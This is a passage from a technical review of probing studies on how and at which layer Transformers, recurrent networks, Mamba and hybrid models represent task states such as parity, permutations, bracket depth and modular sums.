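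The task shift is a task's average minus the overall average, and the architecture shift is calculated the same way for an architecture. The remainder, or interaction, is what is left of a result after subtracting the overall average and both shifts.

The Transformer scores 0.394 on parity at layer 1. The average of all 15 scores at this layer is 0.523. Parity's average across the five architectures is 0.298, a shift of −0.225, and the Transformer's average across the three tasks is 0.559, a shift of +0.036. Adding both shifts to the overall average gives a predicted score of 0.523 − 0.225 + 0.036 = 0.334, which leaves a remainder of 0.060.

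To turn these numbers into shares, we square each quantity and add up the squares over the 15 combinations. The total squared distance from the overall average is 1.802. The task shifts contribute 1.700 (94.3%), the architecture shifts 0.047 (2.6%) and the remainders 0.056 (3.1%). By this measure, the layer-1 scores depend almost entirely on the task.

That result depends heavily on the choice of tasks and layer, as the same calculation shows for other selections.

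| Tasks included | Layer | Task | Architecture | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| All three | 1 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| All three | 2 | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Parity and S3 only | 0 | 0% | 72% | 27% |
| Parity and S3 only | 1 | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Parity and S3 only | 2 | 0% | 93% | 7% |

Without Dyck depth, the task's share at layer 1 falls from 94% to 2%. At that layer, every architecture scores close to 1 on Dyck depth and at most 0.52 on the other two tasks, so nearly all of the task effect comes from the difference between Dyck depth and the other two. Parity and S3 have similar averages at every layer. A study of only these two tasks would have concluded that layer profiles depend mainly on the architecture.

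The LSTM and the GRU account for about 96% of the large architecture share at layer 2, one far below the average and the other far above. The Transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 are much closer together. The large share therefore doesn't support the usual division between recurrent and attention-based networks either.

Some of the apparent effect of architecture, and of its interaction with task, is also due to chance. At layer 1 with all three tasks included, the standard deviations in the main table imply that differences between seeds alone would produce about 30% of the variation that task doesn't explain. Most of this seed variation comes from the Transformers and GRUs trained on parity.

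### Variation between training runs

At layer 2 on parity, the four Transformers' probe scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.95. In the lowest-scoring run, as in an LSTM, the state is hardly readable until the last layer, while in the highest-scoring run it is almost fully readable one layer earlier. The Transformers' average at layer 2 is 0.205 above Mamba's, but with four runs of each, that difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it is weak evidence that Transformers make parity readable earlier than Mamba does. The evidence is stronger for Dyck depth, where the Transformer's lead over Mamba at layer 0 is about four times its standard error.

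The seeds may have led to different algorithms. Li and colleagues found two kinds of solution in Transformers trained on permutations. One kind computes whether the permutation is odd or even by about layer 2, then computes the exact permutation in later layers.

The GRUs vary even more. Jiang reports that a probe could read parity perfectly at layer 0 in one run, while probes in the other three runs scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The average, 0.428, is therefore far from all four scores. Jiang suggests that in the exceptional run the GRU's gate computes parity directly from the input vectors.

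The individual GRU scores at layer 2 can also be inferred from the published averages and standard deviations. On parity, the four runs average 0.819 with a standard deviation of 0.362. Because no score can exceed 1, this is the largest standard deviation possible with that average, and it occurs only if three runs scored 1 and the fourth about 0.28. If the run that was readable at layer 0 stayed readable, the four GRUs first made parity fully readable at layers 0, 2, 2 and 3. By the same reasoning, three GRUs must have scored at or very near 1 on S3 at layer 2, and the fourth near 0.36. Full readability therefore typically first appears at the last layer in the LSTM but not in the GRU, even though the GRU's averages are highest there.

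The LSTMs trained on parity were much more consistent, with standard deviations of at most 0.018 at layers 0 to 2. Seed variation therefore differs between combinations of architecture and task, and a single run would have been misleading for the GRU or the Transformer, though not for the LSTM on parity.

### Why the LSTM is late

The LSTM's profile is surprising because one recurrent layer is enough for parity in theory, and was enough for much harder groups in experiments by Merrill and colleagues. *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models* (2020) gives a construction for parity with only three hidden units and 12 parameters. Yet in Jiang's LSTMs, the average score was only 0.203 after three of the four layers.

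The LSTM may still have learned a recurrent solution despite its late profile. Jiang tested the networks on strings of 120 symbols, three times the training length.

| Architecture | Parity | S3 | Dyck depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 61.6% |
| Mamba | 77.3% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Transformer | 66.6% | 42.1% | 37.4% |

A network that had only learned a method for strings of 40 symbols would probably not score 100% at this length, so the LSTM probably updates a running state at each step. This doesn't explain why that state appears in the residual stream so late.

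One possible reason is that training rewards only the final answer, regardless of which layer computes it. A one-layer network has to use its only layer, but a four-layer network could use any of them. This is consistent with the GRUs, which apparently used different layers in different runs, but it does not explain why all four LSTMs used the last layer.

Another possibility is that an earlier LSTM layer holds the parity in its memory without writing it to the residual stream, which is all that Jiang probed. This could happen because an LSTM layer has an output gate that controls how much of its memory it passes on. A GRU has no such gate and outputs its whole memory. Probing the LSTM's memory at each layer would test this possibility.

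The test on longer strings also shows that making a feature readable in an earlier layer does not imply better generalization. The Transformer makes Dyck depth readable earliest but has the lowest accuracy at 120 symbols. It learns a separate vector for each position, which puts it at a disadvantage beyond its training length, but using ALiBi or RoPE to encode position instead did not close the gap. On all three tasks, the LSTM did best, followed by Mamba and then the Transformer. Accuracy on longer strings thus varies with architecture more consistently than the layer profiles do.

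### Profiles in pretrained language models

Networks with four layers leave little room for a gradual build-up, so Jiang repeated the measurements on two small pretrained language models, Pythia-160M (a Transformer with 12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers). *Mamba* (2023), the paper that introduced the architecture, reports that its models and the Pythia models used the same tokenizer, dataset and training length of 300 billion tokens. A difference between the two is therefore unlikely to come from the pretraining data.

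Jiang fine-tuned each model on the three tasks with four seeds. For parity and Dyck depth, Jiang replaced the input embedding and the output layer, so the models kept only their pretrained middle layers. It makes more sense to compare where a state appears as a share of the network's depth than by layer number. Layer numbers would be misleading because a Mamba layer has about half as many parameters as a Pythia layer.

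The main contrast reappeared in these models. On parity, probe accuracy rose gradually across Pythia's layers, while in Mamba the state became readable only in late layers. On Dyck depth, the depth was readable within Pythia's first few layers, while accuracy rose more slowly in Mamba. Raw probe accuracy reached about 98% or 99% in both models on these two tasks. On S3, the best layers reached only 63% in Pythia and 79% in Mamba, so the models had not learned the task well enough for their layer-by-layer results to show much about how a network solves it.

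To move beyond artificial strings, Jiang labelled each token in Python functions with the number of brackets open at that point. Pythia came within one percentage point of its best accuracy at 55% of its depth (layer 6 of 0–11), and Mamba did so at 83% (layer 19 of 0–23). The order was the same on Dyck depth, and the result held across four fine-tuning seeds.

The Python labels are crude, however. The count includes brackets inside comments and text strings, which do not affect the program's structure. Most tokens also have few open brackets, and only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred in a sample of 2,000 chunks of code. Probes therefore already reached 86% accuracy at Pythia's first layer and 82% at Mamba's. When each label was weighted equally, accuracy was as much as 55 percentage points lower. The benchmark supports the claim that Pythia approaches its best accuracy earlier, but it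 barely tests how well either model represents deep nesting.

Fine-tuning may itself create the representation that the probe then finds. To avoid this, Jiang also probed the larger Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B without training them on the tasks, using two seeds. Jiang wrote the inputs in each model's vocabulary and aligned the two models' layers before comparing them. The table gives the highest raw accuracy at any layer and, where Jiang reports it, which layer that was. "Top of stack" is the type of the most recently opened bracket that is still open.

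| Quantity | Chance | Pythia-1.4B | Mamba-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck depth | 9% | 73%, layer 3 of 24 | 76%, layer 24 of 49 |
| Top of stack | 50% | 86%, layer 7 of 24 | 84%, layer 27 of 49 |
| Parity | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| S3 | 17% | 22% | 28% |

Probe accuracy for both bracket quantities peaks in the first third of Pythia's layers and about halfway through Mamba's. The two models reach similar accuracies, so the difference in position is not simply due to one model representing brackets much better. Neither model had been trained to predict the probed quantities, so fine-tuning is less likely to explain why Transformers peak early on brackets.

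Probes could barely decode parity or S3 at any layer of either model. Predicting ordinary text rarely requires keeping a running parity. Because probe accuracy stayed near chance, the profiles have no meaningful peak, and the frozen models cannot show whether the late profiles on these two tasks carry over to larger scale. For parity, the only evidence beyond the four-layer networks comes from the fine-tuned models.

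## Controlled tests of what in the task shapes the profile

In Jiang's networks, parity and S3 have similar layer profiles, but Dyck depth has a very different one. To predict the profile for a new task, a researcher would need to know which property parity and S3 share and Dyck depth lacks. Jiang proposed one, withdrew the proposal, and then tested other ideas on newly trained networks.

### The prefix-update explanation

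S3's profile resembled parity's, which suggests that commutativity doesn't shape the profile. A task is commutative if the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result. Parity and Dyck depth both depend only on counts, while S3 depends on order. If commutativity shaped the profile, parity would have resembled Dyck depth, and S3 would have differed from both.

In the June version, Jiang therefore distinguished stack tasks from "prefix updates", such as parity and S3, in which the network revises a running answer with each input. Jiang treated Dyck depth as a stack task, and suggested that attention could gather the evidence about depth from the whole string at once while recurrent networks and state-space models refined the stack over several layers. Removing Mamba's short convolution, which mixes each input with the few before it, divided the tasks in the same way. It lowered accuracy by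 12.6 percentage points on S3 and 6.8 on parity, but had no significant effect on Dyck depth.

The explanation fails because Dyck depth, a running count of open brackets, is also a prefix update. Jiang checked this at 17,844 positions and found no exceptions. Depth also does not determine the stack's contents. The strings ( [ and [ ( both have depth 2 but require different stacks. All three tasks therefore share the property that was supposed to separate them. Jiang now calls the contrast "extensional", meaning that it only lists which tasks belong to each group.

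The rewritten paper is now mainly about whether deleting a direction from a network can show that the network needs it. The contrast between tasks, which was the main result in June, is now only the observation that motivated the work. Jiang also corrected one of the controls, a Transformer with an added gate. In the June version, Jiang gave the gate's size as about 100 parameters per layer and used this control to isolate the effect of gating. The gate actually has 32,896, and Jiang had narrowed the MLPs to make room for it, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the gate from that of the narrower MLPs.

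### Changing only the target

Parity and Dyck depth differ in their inputs, the number of possible answers and what the network must predict. Jiang's experiment changes only what the network must predict. All the networks receive the same strings with two types of bracket, but one group learns to predict the top of the stack (the type of the most recent unclosed bracket) and the other learns to predict the depth. Jiang then probes both groups for the top of the stack at the same positions.

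This would be too easy at many positions. Right after an opening bracket, for example, the top of the stack is the current symbol. Jiang therefore scores only positions where a closing bracket exposes an opening bracket from at least eight symbols earlier. At these positions, a probe that receives only the current symbol or only the position does no better than guessing, but one that receives the number of brackets of each kind so far still reaches 75%. For instance, if the string so far contains one more ( than ) and equal numbers of [ and ], the top must be round.

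To remove this shortcut, Jiang built a contrast set of strings with different answers but the same counts and the same last four symbols. For example, if X is a well-nested stretch of at least eight symbols, the strings ( [ X and [ ( X contain the same symbols and end the same way, but the top is square in the first and round in the second. A probe that uses only counts and the last four symbols must score exactly 0.500 on this set, and Jiang confirmed that it did in every case.

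The table gives probe accuracy for the top of the stack on the contrast set, averaged over four seeds. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training target | Architecture | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of stack | Transformer | 0.530 | 0.728 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Top of stack | Mamba | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.804 | 1.000 |
| Depth | Transformer | 0.498 | 0.545 | 0.543 | 0.542 |
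| Depth | Mamba | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Depth, two classes | Transformer | 0.500 | 0.547 | 0.560 | 0.572 |
| Depth, two classes | Mamba | 0.535 | 0.529 | 0.548 | 0.525 |

Layer 2 is the most informative, because a network trained to report the top of the stack has to make that symbol readable at layer 3 to give its answer. The two groups already differ widely at layer 2, with accuracies of 0.961 and 0.804 against 0.503 to 0.560. The gap remains when the depth target has only two classes, so the number of possible answers does not explain it. A nonlinear probe also failed to find the missing information in the depth-trained networks.

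It makes sense that training on depth leaves the top of the stack unreadable, because a network can track depth without distinguishing the bracket types. The earlier *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found a weaker effect in image classifiers. Training made the features those networks had to classify easier to decode and irrelevant features harder to decode, but the irrelevant ones could still be decoded above chance. One likely reason is that image features are already present in the pixels, whereas a network has to match brackets to find the top of the stack.

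The experiment also shows that when a network's own answer becomes readable depends on its training target, not on the inputs alone. On bracket strings, the answer of a Transformer trained on depth is readable at layer 0, as in the main experiments, while the answer of one trained on the top of the stack is still close to chance there. Architecture matters too. When the target is the top of the stack, the Transformer leads Mamba at layer 2 by about 4.6 standard errors, calculated from the published spreads.

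Two tasks that require the same information can still produce different profiles. Jiang trained further networks to predict the next valid closing bracket. At any given position, that bracket is determined by the top of the stack and also identifies it, since an open square bracket must be closed by a square bracket. But these networks were trained at every position with an open bracket, not only at the positions that Jiang probes. The Transformer's accuracy at layer 1 rose from 0.728 to 0.989, while Mamba's at layer 2 rose only from 0.804 to 0.855.

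The training objective also affects layer structure in language models. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models pretrained identically except for the objective. One learned to predict the next token, and the other learned to restore corrupted text, which is a diffusion objective. The diffusion objective produced an unusual structure in which the early layers are highly redundant. The comparison measured how similar the layers are to one another and did not test what a probe can read from them.

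### The number of answers and the probe itself

Jiang next tested whether profiles depend on the number of possible answers rather than on the kind of task. Mamba networks learned either to count modulo 2, 3 or 4, or to report the top of a stack with 2, 3 or 4 bracket types. Jiang summarized each profile by the chance-corrected area under it, which is larger when the answer becomes readable earlier.

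| Possible answers | Counting modulo that number | Top of stack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.326 | 0.689 |
| 3 | 0.236 | 0.696 |
| 4 | 0.242 | 0.717 |

All six networks solved their tasks with at least 99% accuracy, so neither the number of answers nor a failure to learn explains the difference. Counting modulo 5 gave an area of 0.382, larger than for any of the smaller moduli, so the area does not simply fall as the number of states grows. Jiang could not make the same comparison for Transformers because they did not learn modular counting well enough with the same amount of training.

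The probe could also create a profile if it learned the task from the activations instead of reading off an answer they already contained. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels that only the probe could learn. Jiang's control probes with shuffled labels follow this method. Their accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer. On Dyck depth, for example, it stayed between 24.15% and 24.32%. Subtracting it from the real accuracy therefore lowers every layer by about the same amount and doesn't change the profile's shape.

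### Predictions fixed in advance

Jiang then ran six tests and wrote down a pass rule for each before training. In one, Jiang checked whether the division between the tasks could predict profiles on new tasks. Jiang predicted a small area under the profile for two tasks with a running update and a large area for a task about stack contents. A prediction counted as correct only if it held for both architectures.

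| New task | Predicted area | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying in base-4 arithmetic | below 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| Three counters modulo 3 | below 0.50 | 0.517 | 0.371 |
| Bracket one below the top of the stack | above 0.60 | 0.654 | 0.585 |

None of the three predictions held. Two narrowly missed in one architecture, but the carrying prediction was far off in both, because carrying rarely requires much memory. Two base-4 digits always produce a carry when they add up to 4 or more, and never do when they add up to 2 or less. The carry depends on the previous column only when the digits add up to exactly 3, which happens a quarter of the time with random digits. A probe given only the current column that guesses in those cases should therefore be right 87.5% of the time. Jiang's current-column probe reached 87.6%. After these results, Jiang stopped using the division to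 predict profiles.

A distinction from the theory fits the three results better. Tasks that involve counting modulo a number are harder for Transformers and Mamba than tasks that do not. Carrying does not involve such counting, because each column either sets the carry or leaves it unchanged. Consistent with this, the modulo-3 counters have the smallest area in both architectures. However, nobody predicted this order before seeing the results, and the distinction does not explain why carrying becomes readable so much earlier than the second bracket on the stack.

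Jiang tested whether a network discards distinctions that its target does not require, sorting four bracket types into two coarse classes and training some networks on the types and others on the classes. As Jiang predicted, probes could identify the classes in networks trained on the types. For networks trained on the classes, Jiang predicted that probes would identify the right type no more than 30% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. That limit was too strict, because a probe that can detect only the class will still name the right type half the time. Probe accuracy reached 59% in the Transformer and 51% in Mamba. Jiang concluded that the networks had kept much of the finer distinction, but Mamba's 51% is no evidence that it kept more than the class, and the Transformer's 59% suggests at most that it kept a little more.

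Jiang also tried to explain why the top of the stack became readable earlier when training covered more positions. Jiang hypothesised that the number of labelled positions matters, and tested this by varying the share of positions with a label from 2% to 100%. The Transformer's accuracy at layer 1 stayed between 0.961 and 0.988. With labels at a random 2% of positions, it reached 0.983, compared with 0.728 when many more labels were placed only at the positions that Jiang probes. For the Transformer, the location of the labels therefore seems to matter more than their number, although Jiang notes that this interpretation came after the results. Mamba responded differently to the same change in training, with its accuracy at layer 2 rising from 0.667 to 0.843 as more positions were labelled.

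Jiang also tested whether the training target affects how much a network depends on a single direction. While the networks ran, Jiang deleted the direction the probe had found and measured the loss of accuracy as a share of accuracy above chance. The largest average losses ranged from 0.40 to 0.95 for networks trained on stack contents and from 0.56 to 0.79 for those trained on depth. These ranges overlap, so the target did not have the predicted effect.

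### The order of attention and state-space layers

The remaining two tests used hybrid networks, which combine attention layers with state-space layers. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had already proved that the best order of these layers depends on the task. For every order, there is a task on which it needs fewer resources than any other order of the same depth. Suppose a network reads a list, then the position of one item in that list, then a long stretch of blanks, and must output the item at the end. If attention comes first, it can look up the item while the list is still within its range, and the state-space layer only has to store that item. If the state-space layer comes first, it has to store the whole list, because the later attention layer can no longer reach it.

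Cooper and colleagues then trained every possible four-layer hybrid on a similar retrieval task with a fixed memory budget. Every network with an attention layer somewhere before a state-space layer reached perfect accuracy in all three runs. No other network did so in any run. The closest, which had only attention layers, reached 87%.

In retrieval tasks, the type of layer also helps predict where information becomes readable. In the eight-layer hybrids that Cooper and colleagues trained on another recall task, probe accuracy rose sharply at the first attention layer. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, found a similar pattern in language models that alternate full attention with layers that need less compute. They hid a piece of information in a long text and trained a probe at every layer to identify it. Probe accuracy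 rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the network.

Jiang looked for a comparable rule in small hybrid networks and first tested two ideas. One idea was that readability at a layer depends on whether the layer uses attention or a state-space update. Readability differed by 0.122 between the two types of layer, less than the 0.15 Jiang had required. The other was that readability depends on the number of attention layers. Networks with the same number differed by up to 0.486 depending on the order of their layers, well above Jiang's limit of 0.10.

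The same data also suggested that, in these four-layer networks, readability at layer 2 might depend on the type of the top layer. Jiang retrained all fourteen possible mixes of the two layer types, seven with attention on top and seven with a state-space layer on top, using four new seeds, and found the same pattern. The two groups averaged 0.9995 and 0.6467 and did not overlap. The top layer runs after layer 2 and cannot change what layer 2 computes on a given input, so it must affect readability during training, by changing what layer 2 learns to supply.

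In a four-layer network, the layer directly above layer 2 is also the top layer, so the experiment could not show which role matters. To separate the two roles, Jiang trained six-layer networks and probed layer 3. Neither the next layer nor the top layer predicted readability there. The measured effect was −0.011, and the required size was at least 0.20. Another rule that Jiang drew from the same data failed on both independent cases used to check it. The pattern at four layers is real, but it gives no general rule for where to expect readable state in a hybrid.

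### Comparing networks at equal accuracy

Jiang also repeated the target swap on Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, and the two models gave similar probe results once Jiang accounted for how well each had learned its task. When each model first reached a fixed task accuracy, the probe for the top of the stack scored 0.844 on Pythia and 0.849 on Mamba. At the end of training, it scored 0.856 and 0.871. An earlier comparison had shown a large gap, with the probe near chance in one Pythia run and at 0.808 in one Mamba run, but those two networks had not learned their task equally well.

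The gap between networks trained on stack contents and those trained on depth did not reappear at this scale either, so Jiang limits that claim to the four-layer networks. Pretraining may partly explain the gap's absence, because the top of the stack was already readable in both models before any training on these tasks, whereas the small networks started from random weights.

Unequal training can also distort comparisons of what architectures can do. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) trained Transformers and state-space models more than 3,000 times on recall and copying tasks. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Mamba's accuracy on recall was near zero at most learning rates and near perfect at a few. An earlier study could have missed those few because it tried only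 a coarse set of values. When the learning rate was tuned more finely, Mamba solved versions of the task that had seemed too hard for it.

General measures of training progress may not reveal the problem. Qiao and colleagues found that their hybrids had almost the same loss on ordinary text throughout training, but differed widely on long texts early in training and became similar only later. Researchers comparing layer profiles should therefore match networks on the task they are studying rather than on overall loss. Even networks with the same accuracy on that task could differ because they learned features in a different order. According to *Representation biases* (2025), the features that a network learns first tend to be more prominent in its representations, and training it on a harder feature first narrows the gap.

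Jiang's four-layer networks solved parity and Dyck depth almost perfectly, so their differences on those tasks are unlikely to come from incomplete learning. The comparisons on S3 are less secure, because the Transformer and Mamba-2 had not fully learned it. For the small networks, the target swap is good evidence that changing what a network must predict can change its layer profile, even when its architecture and inputs stay the same. None of the rules Jiang tested can predict the new profile, so researchers still have to measure it for each task.

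## Repeated training runs: one task, several algorithms

Parity was readable at very different depths in Jiang's four Transformers, but the probe scores don't show whether the networks had learned different algorithms. Li and colleagues studied this question with permutation composition, a task in which the network must give the current arrangement of a set of objects after every move. They trained Transformers on S3 (the permutations of three objects) and on S5 (the permutations of five). For each, they used a million sequences of 100 moves and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. Most runs used Pythia-160M.

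### Four algorithms and their probe curves

Let aₜ be the move at position t, and let sₜ = a₁a₂…aₜ be the combined effect of the first t moves, read from left to right. Each position starts with its own move aₜ and has to end with the state sₜ. Li and colleagues worked out four ways to compute sₜ from the moves, and what a probe would find at each layer.

The sequential algorithm is the step-by-step method from the parity example, in which each layer finishes one more position by computing sₜ = sₜ₋₁aₜ. In a sequence of T moves, a probe at layer l can therefore read the correct state at about l/T of the positions. (The exact figure is (l + 1)/T, because the first position needs no work.)

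The parallel algorithm finishes every position within a fixed number of layers, so probe accuracy would jump to 100% within those few layers. On S3 the algorithm can use the two counts described earlier, but S5 probably has no such algorithm.

The associative algorithm is the pairwise method. It relies on the fact that the grouping of the moves doesn't matter, since a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄). If h(t, l) is what position t holds after layer l, the rule is

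h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1).

Position 4 holds a₃a₄ after layer 1. At layer 2 it combines this with a₁a₂ from position 2, which gives s₄. In general, after layer l, each position has combined its last 2ˡ moves, so a probe can read the correct state at a fraction 2ˡ/T of the positions.

The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into two parts. The first is the arrangement's parity, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to produce. The network computes parity for all positions at once in a few early layers, by counting the moves that are themselves odd. The second part is the remaining information needed to identify the arrangement, which on S3 means which of the three arrangements with the right parity it is. The network builds this part in pairs, as in the associative algorithm. The share of positions with a finished state is again 2ˡ/T, but a probe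 for parity reaches 100% early.

The table gives the values of these curves for T = 64. The last two columns also include correct guesses made by chance on S3, assuming that the moves are random and that the network encodes the parity from layer 1 onward. For an unfinished state, a probe guesses correctly one time in six with no information about the state, or one time in three if it can decode the parity.

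| Layer | Finished, sequential | Finished, associative or parity-associative | Probe accuracy on S3, associative | Probe accuracy on S3, parity-associative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 19% | 35% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 22% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 13% | 27% | 42% |
| 4 | 6% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 6 | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sequential algorithm would need 63 layers to finish all 64 positions. A 12-layer Pythia that solves sequences of 100 moves can't be using it, because in 12 layers the algorithm would get through only the first 13.

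By the same arithmetic, four layers that each only doubled the number of moves covered would cover 16 moves, for a chance-normalized score of 0.40 on strings of 40 symbols. Jiang's four-layer Transformers scored 0.91 on S3, so they must have merged more than two stretches per layer or used some of the parallel shortcut.

### What the trained networks learned

On both S3 and S5, every network that Li and colleagues analysed in detail fitted either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm. They found no sign of the fully parallel algorithm, even on S3, where it is possible. In both kinds of network, the state probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth.

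The difference shows up when the probe predicts parity. Parity was linearly readable from early layers in the parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative networks. Two Transformers with the same architecture, task and training data can therefore differ in whether they represent parity early.

Activation patching gave matching results. Li and colleagues changed the first move of a sequence and ran the network on the changed version. At one layer, they replaced the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the original run, then checked whether the output returned to the original answer. In the associative networks, the number of positions they had to restore grew exponentially with each layer, as expected if each layer passes information about the first move twice as far along.

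The parity-associative networks behaved differently in the middle layers, where restoring the earlier positions brought back part of the answer but left its parity wrong. This happened because the last position had already computed the parity from the changed move. This shows that the network uses the parity that the probe finds. The two methods always sorted a network into the same group.

The attention weights differ too. Li and colleagues measured the share of sequence lengths at which each attention head clearly attended more to odd moves than to even ones. In a parity-associative network trained on S3, the two strongest heads did so at 90% and 86% of lengths, while no head in an associative network trained on the same task did so at more than 4%.

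Networks with the same algorithm can still lay out the states differently. In the parity-associative networks trained on S3, the six states form a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements at one end and the three odd ones at the other. The networks differ in which even arrangement is opposite which odd one.

The algorithm also affects how well a network handles longer sequences. Both kinds are nearly perfect up to about the training length and then fail abruptly, but the associative networks generally stay accurate on longer sequences. Parity-associative networks still get the parity right for a while after they start getting the arrangement wrong. Li and colleagues caution that their tests can rule an algorithm out but can't prove that a network runs exactly the idealized version.

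### What decides between the two algorithms

Changing only the order of the training data could switch a network from one algorithm to the other. To see what else matters, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, starting from pretrained or random weights, with up to 12 data orders. They classified each network by how it generalized to longer sequences after 10,000 training steps, because the two kinds of network already differ by then.

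GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm when pretrained and the parity-associative one when trained from scratch. Model size made little difference.

GPT-2 and Pythia are both Transformers, but they encode positions differently, and Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel rather than in sequence. Li and colleagues did not test which of these differences matters. These details and the starting weights change how likely a model is to learn each algorithm, so one run per model would not have revealed the pattern.

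Training on another task first can have a much larger effect on which algorithm a network is likely to learn. When Li and colleagues first trained the networks to predict only the parity of the state, both GPT-2 and Pythia then learned the parity-associative algorithm. Even pretrained Pythia models did so, although they otherwise favoured the associative algorithm.

A different kind of initial training had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues generated documents made of S3 moves, each with its own mix of common and rare moves, and trained randomly initialized networks to predict the next move. All of these networks later learned the associative algorithm. Training on completely random documents did not change the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm, so extra training alone does not explain the effect. Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them also had no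 clear effect. Two of five GPT-2 models learned the associative algorithm, and three learned the parity-associative one.

Jiang's target swap showed that changing what a network is trained to predict can change its layer profile. These experiments also show that an earlier training target can still affect the profile after the network is trained on a new task.

### Clock and pizza

Small networks trained to add numbers were an earlier example of two algorithms for one task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer Transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which is like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. Many of the networks placed the numbers on a circle, with the number a at angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that can differ between networks.

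The clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying coordinates, as in

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and attention can supply the multiplication. Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line it is, as if choosing a slice of pizza. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units. The score is

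|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor makes the answer unreliable when a and b lie almost opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles with different values of k reduces this problem. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

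To test how attention affects the choice, they mixed normal attention weights M with constant ones:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. With α near 0, the network can hardly choose where to attend, and it learned the pizza algorithm. With α near 1, it learned the clock algorithm. The switch between them was sharp, and it came at a higher α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but does little for attention, which still assigns only one number to each pair of positions.

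These findings apply only to networks that place the numbers on circles. Among networks that solved the task, 34% of those with one layer did this, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of those networks to future work.

Two papers from 2025 argue that the clock and the pizza are less different than they appear. One of them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues), treats both as versions of one abstract algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons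 with the same k narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and the correct sum is the candidate that all the sets share. The number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This description fitted both Transformers and plain MLPs.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also share almost the same representation. They examined the inputs to the first layer of MLP neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same k formed the filled disc of midpoints that the pizza algorithm predicts, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. They confirmed the similarity statistically on at least 703 newly trained networks.

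One design, an MLP that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors, did differ. It represents each number's position on the circle separately, which produces a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

The difference matters for probing, however, because the disc stays the same when a and b trade places. No probe can recover from it which number came first, but a linear probe can read the first number from the torus. In deeper networks, the torus design also produced the circle of answers directly in the next layer, while the other designs often formed another disc first. Whether two networks "share a representation" can therefore depend on how much detail the comparison keeps.

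### Combining two permutations

A similar dispute arose over group composition, in which a network receives two permutations and must give their product. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that small networks turn each permutation into a matrix, multiply the two matrices and check which answer fits the result best. Each group has several such sets of matrices, called irreducible representations. All the networks appeared to use this algorithm, but which sets they used and the order in which they learned them varied with the seed.

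In the S5 network that the paper examined most closely, the outputs relied on two of these sets. The simpler one records only whether a permutation is odd or even. The network learned this set after about 250 passes through the training data and the other after about 50,000. Li and colleagues' parity-associative networks also learned parity first and the full arrangement later.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, which doesn't require multiplying matrices, a neuron tests whether the product belongs to a particular set, such as all permutations that send item 1 to place 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel exactly when the product is in that set. With five items and five places there are 25 such sets, which together identify every permutation in S5.

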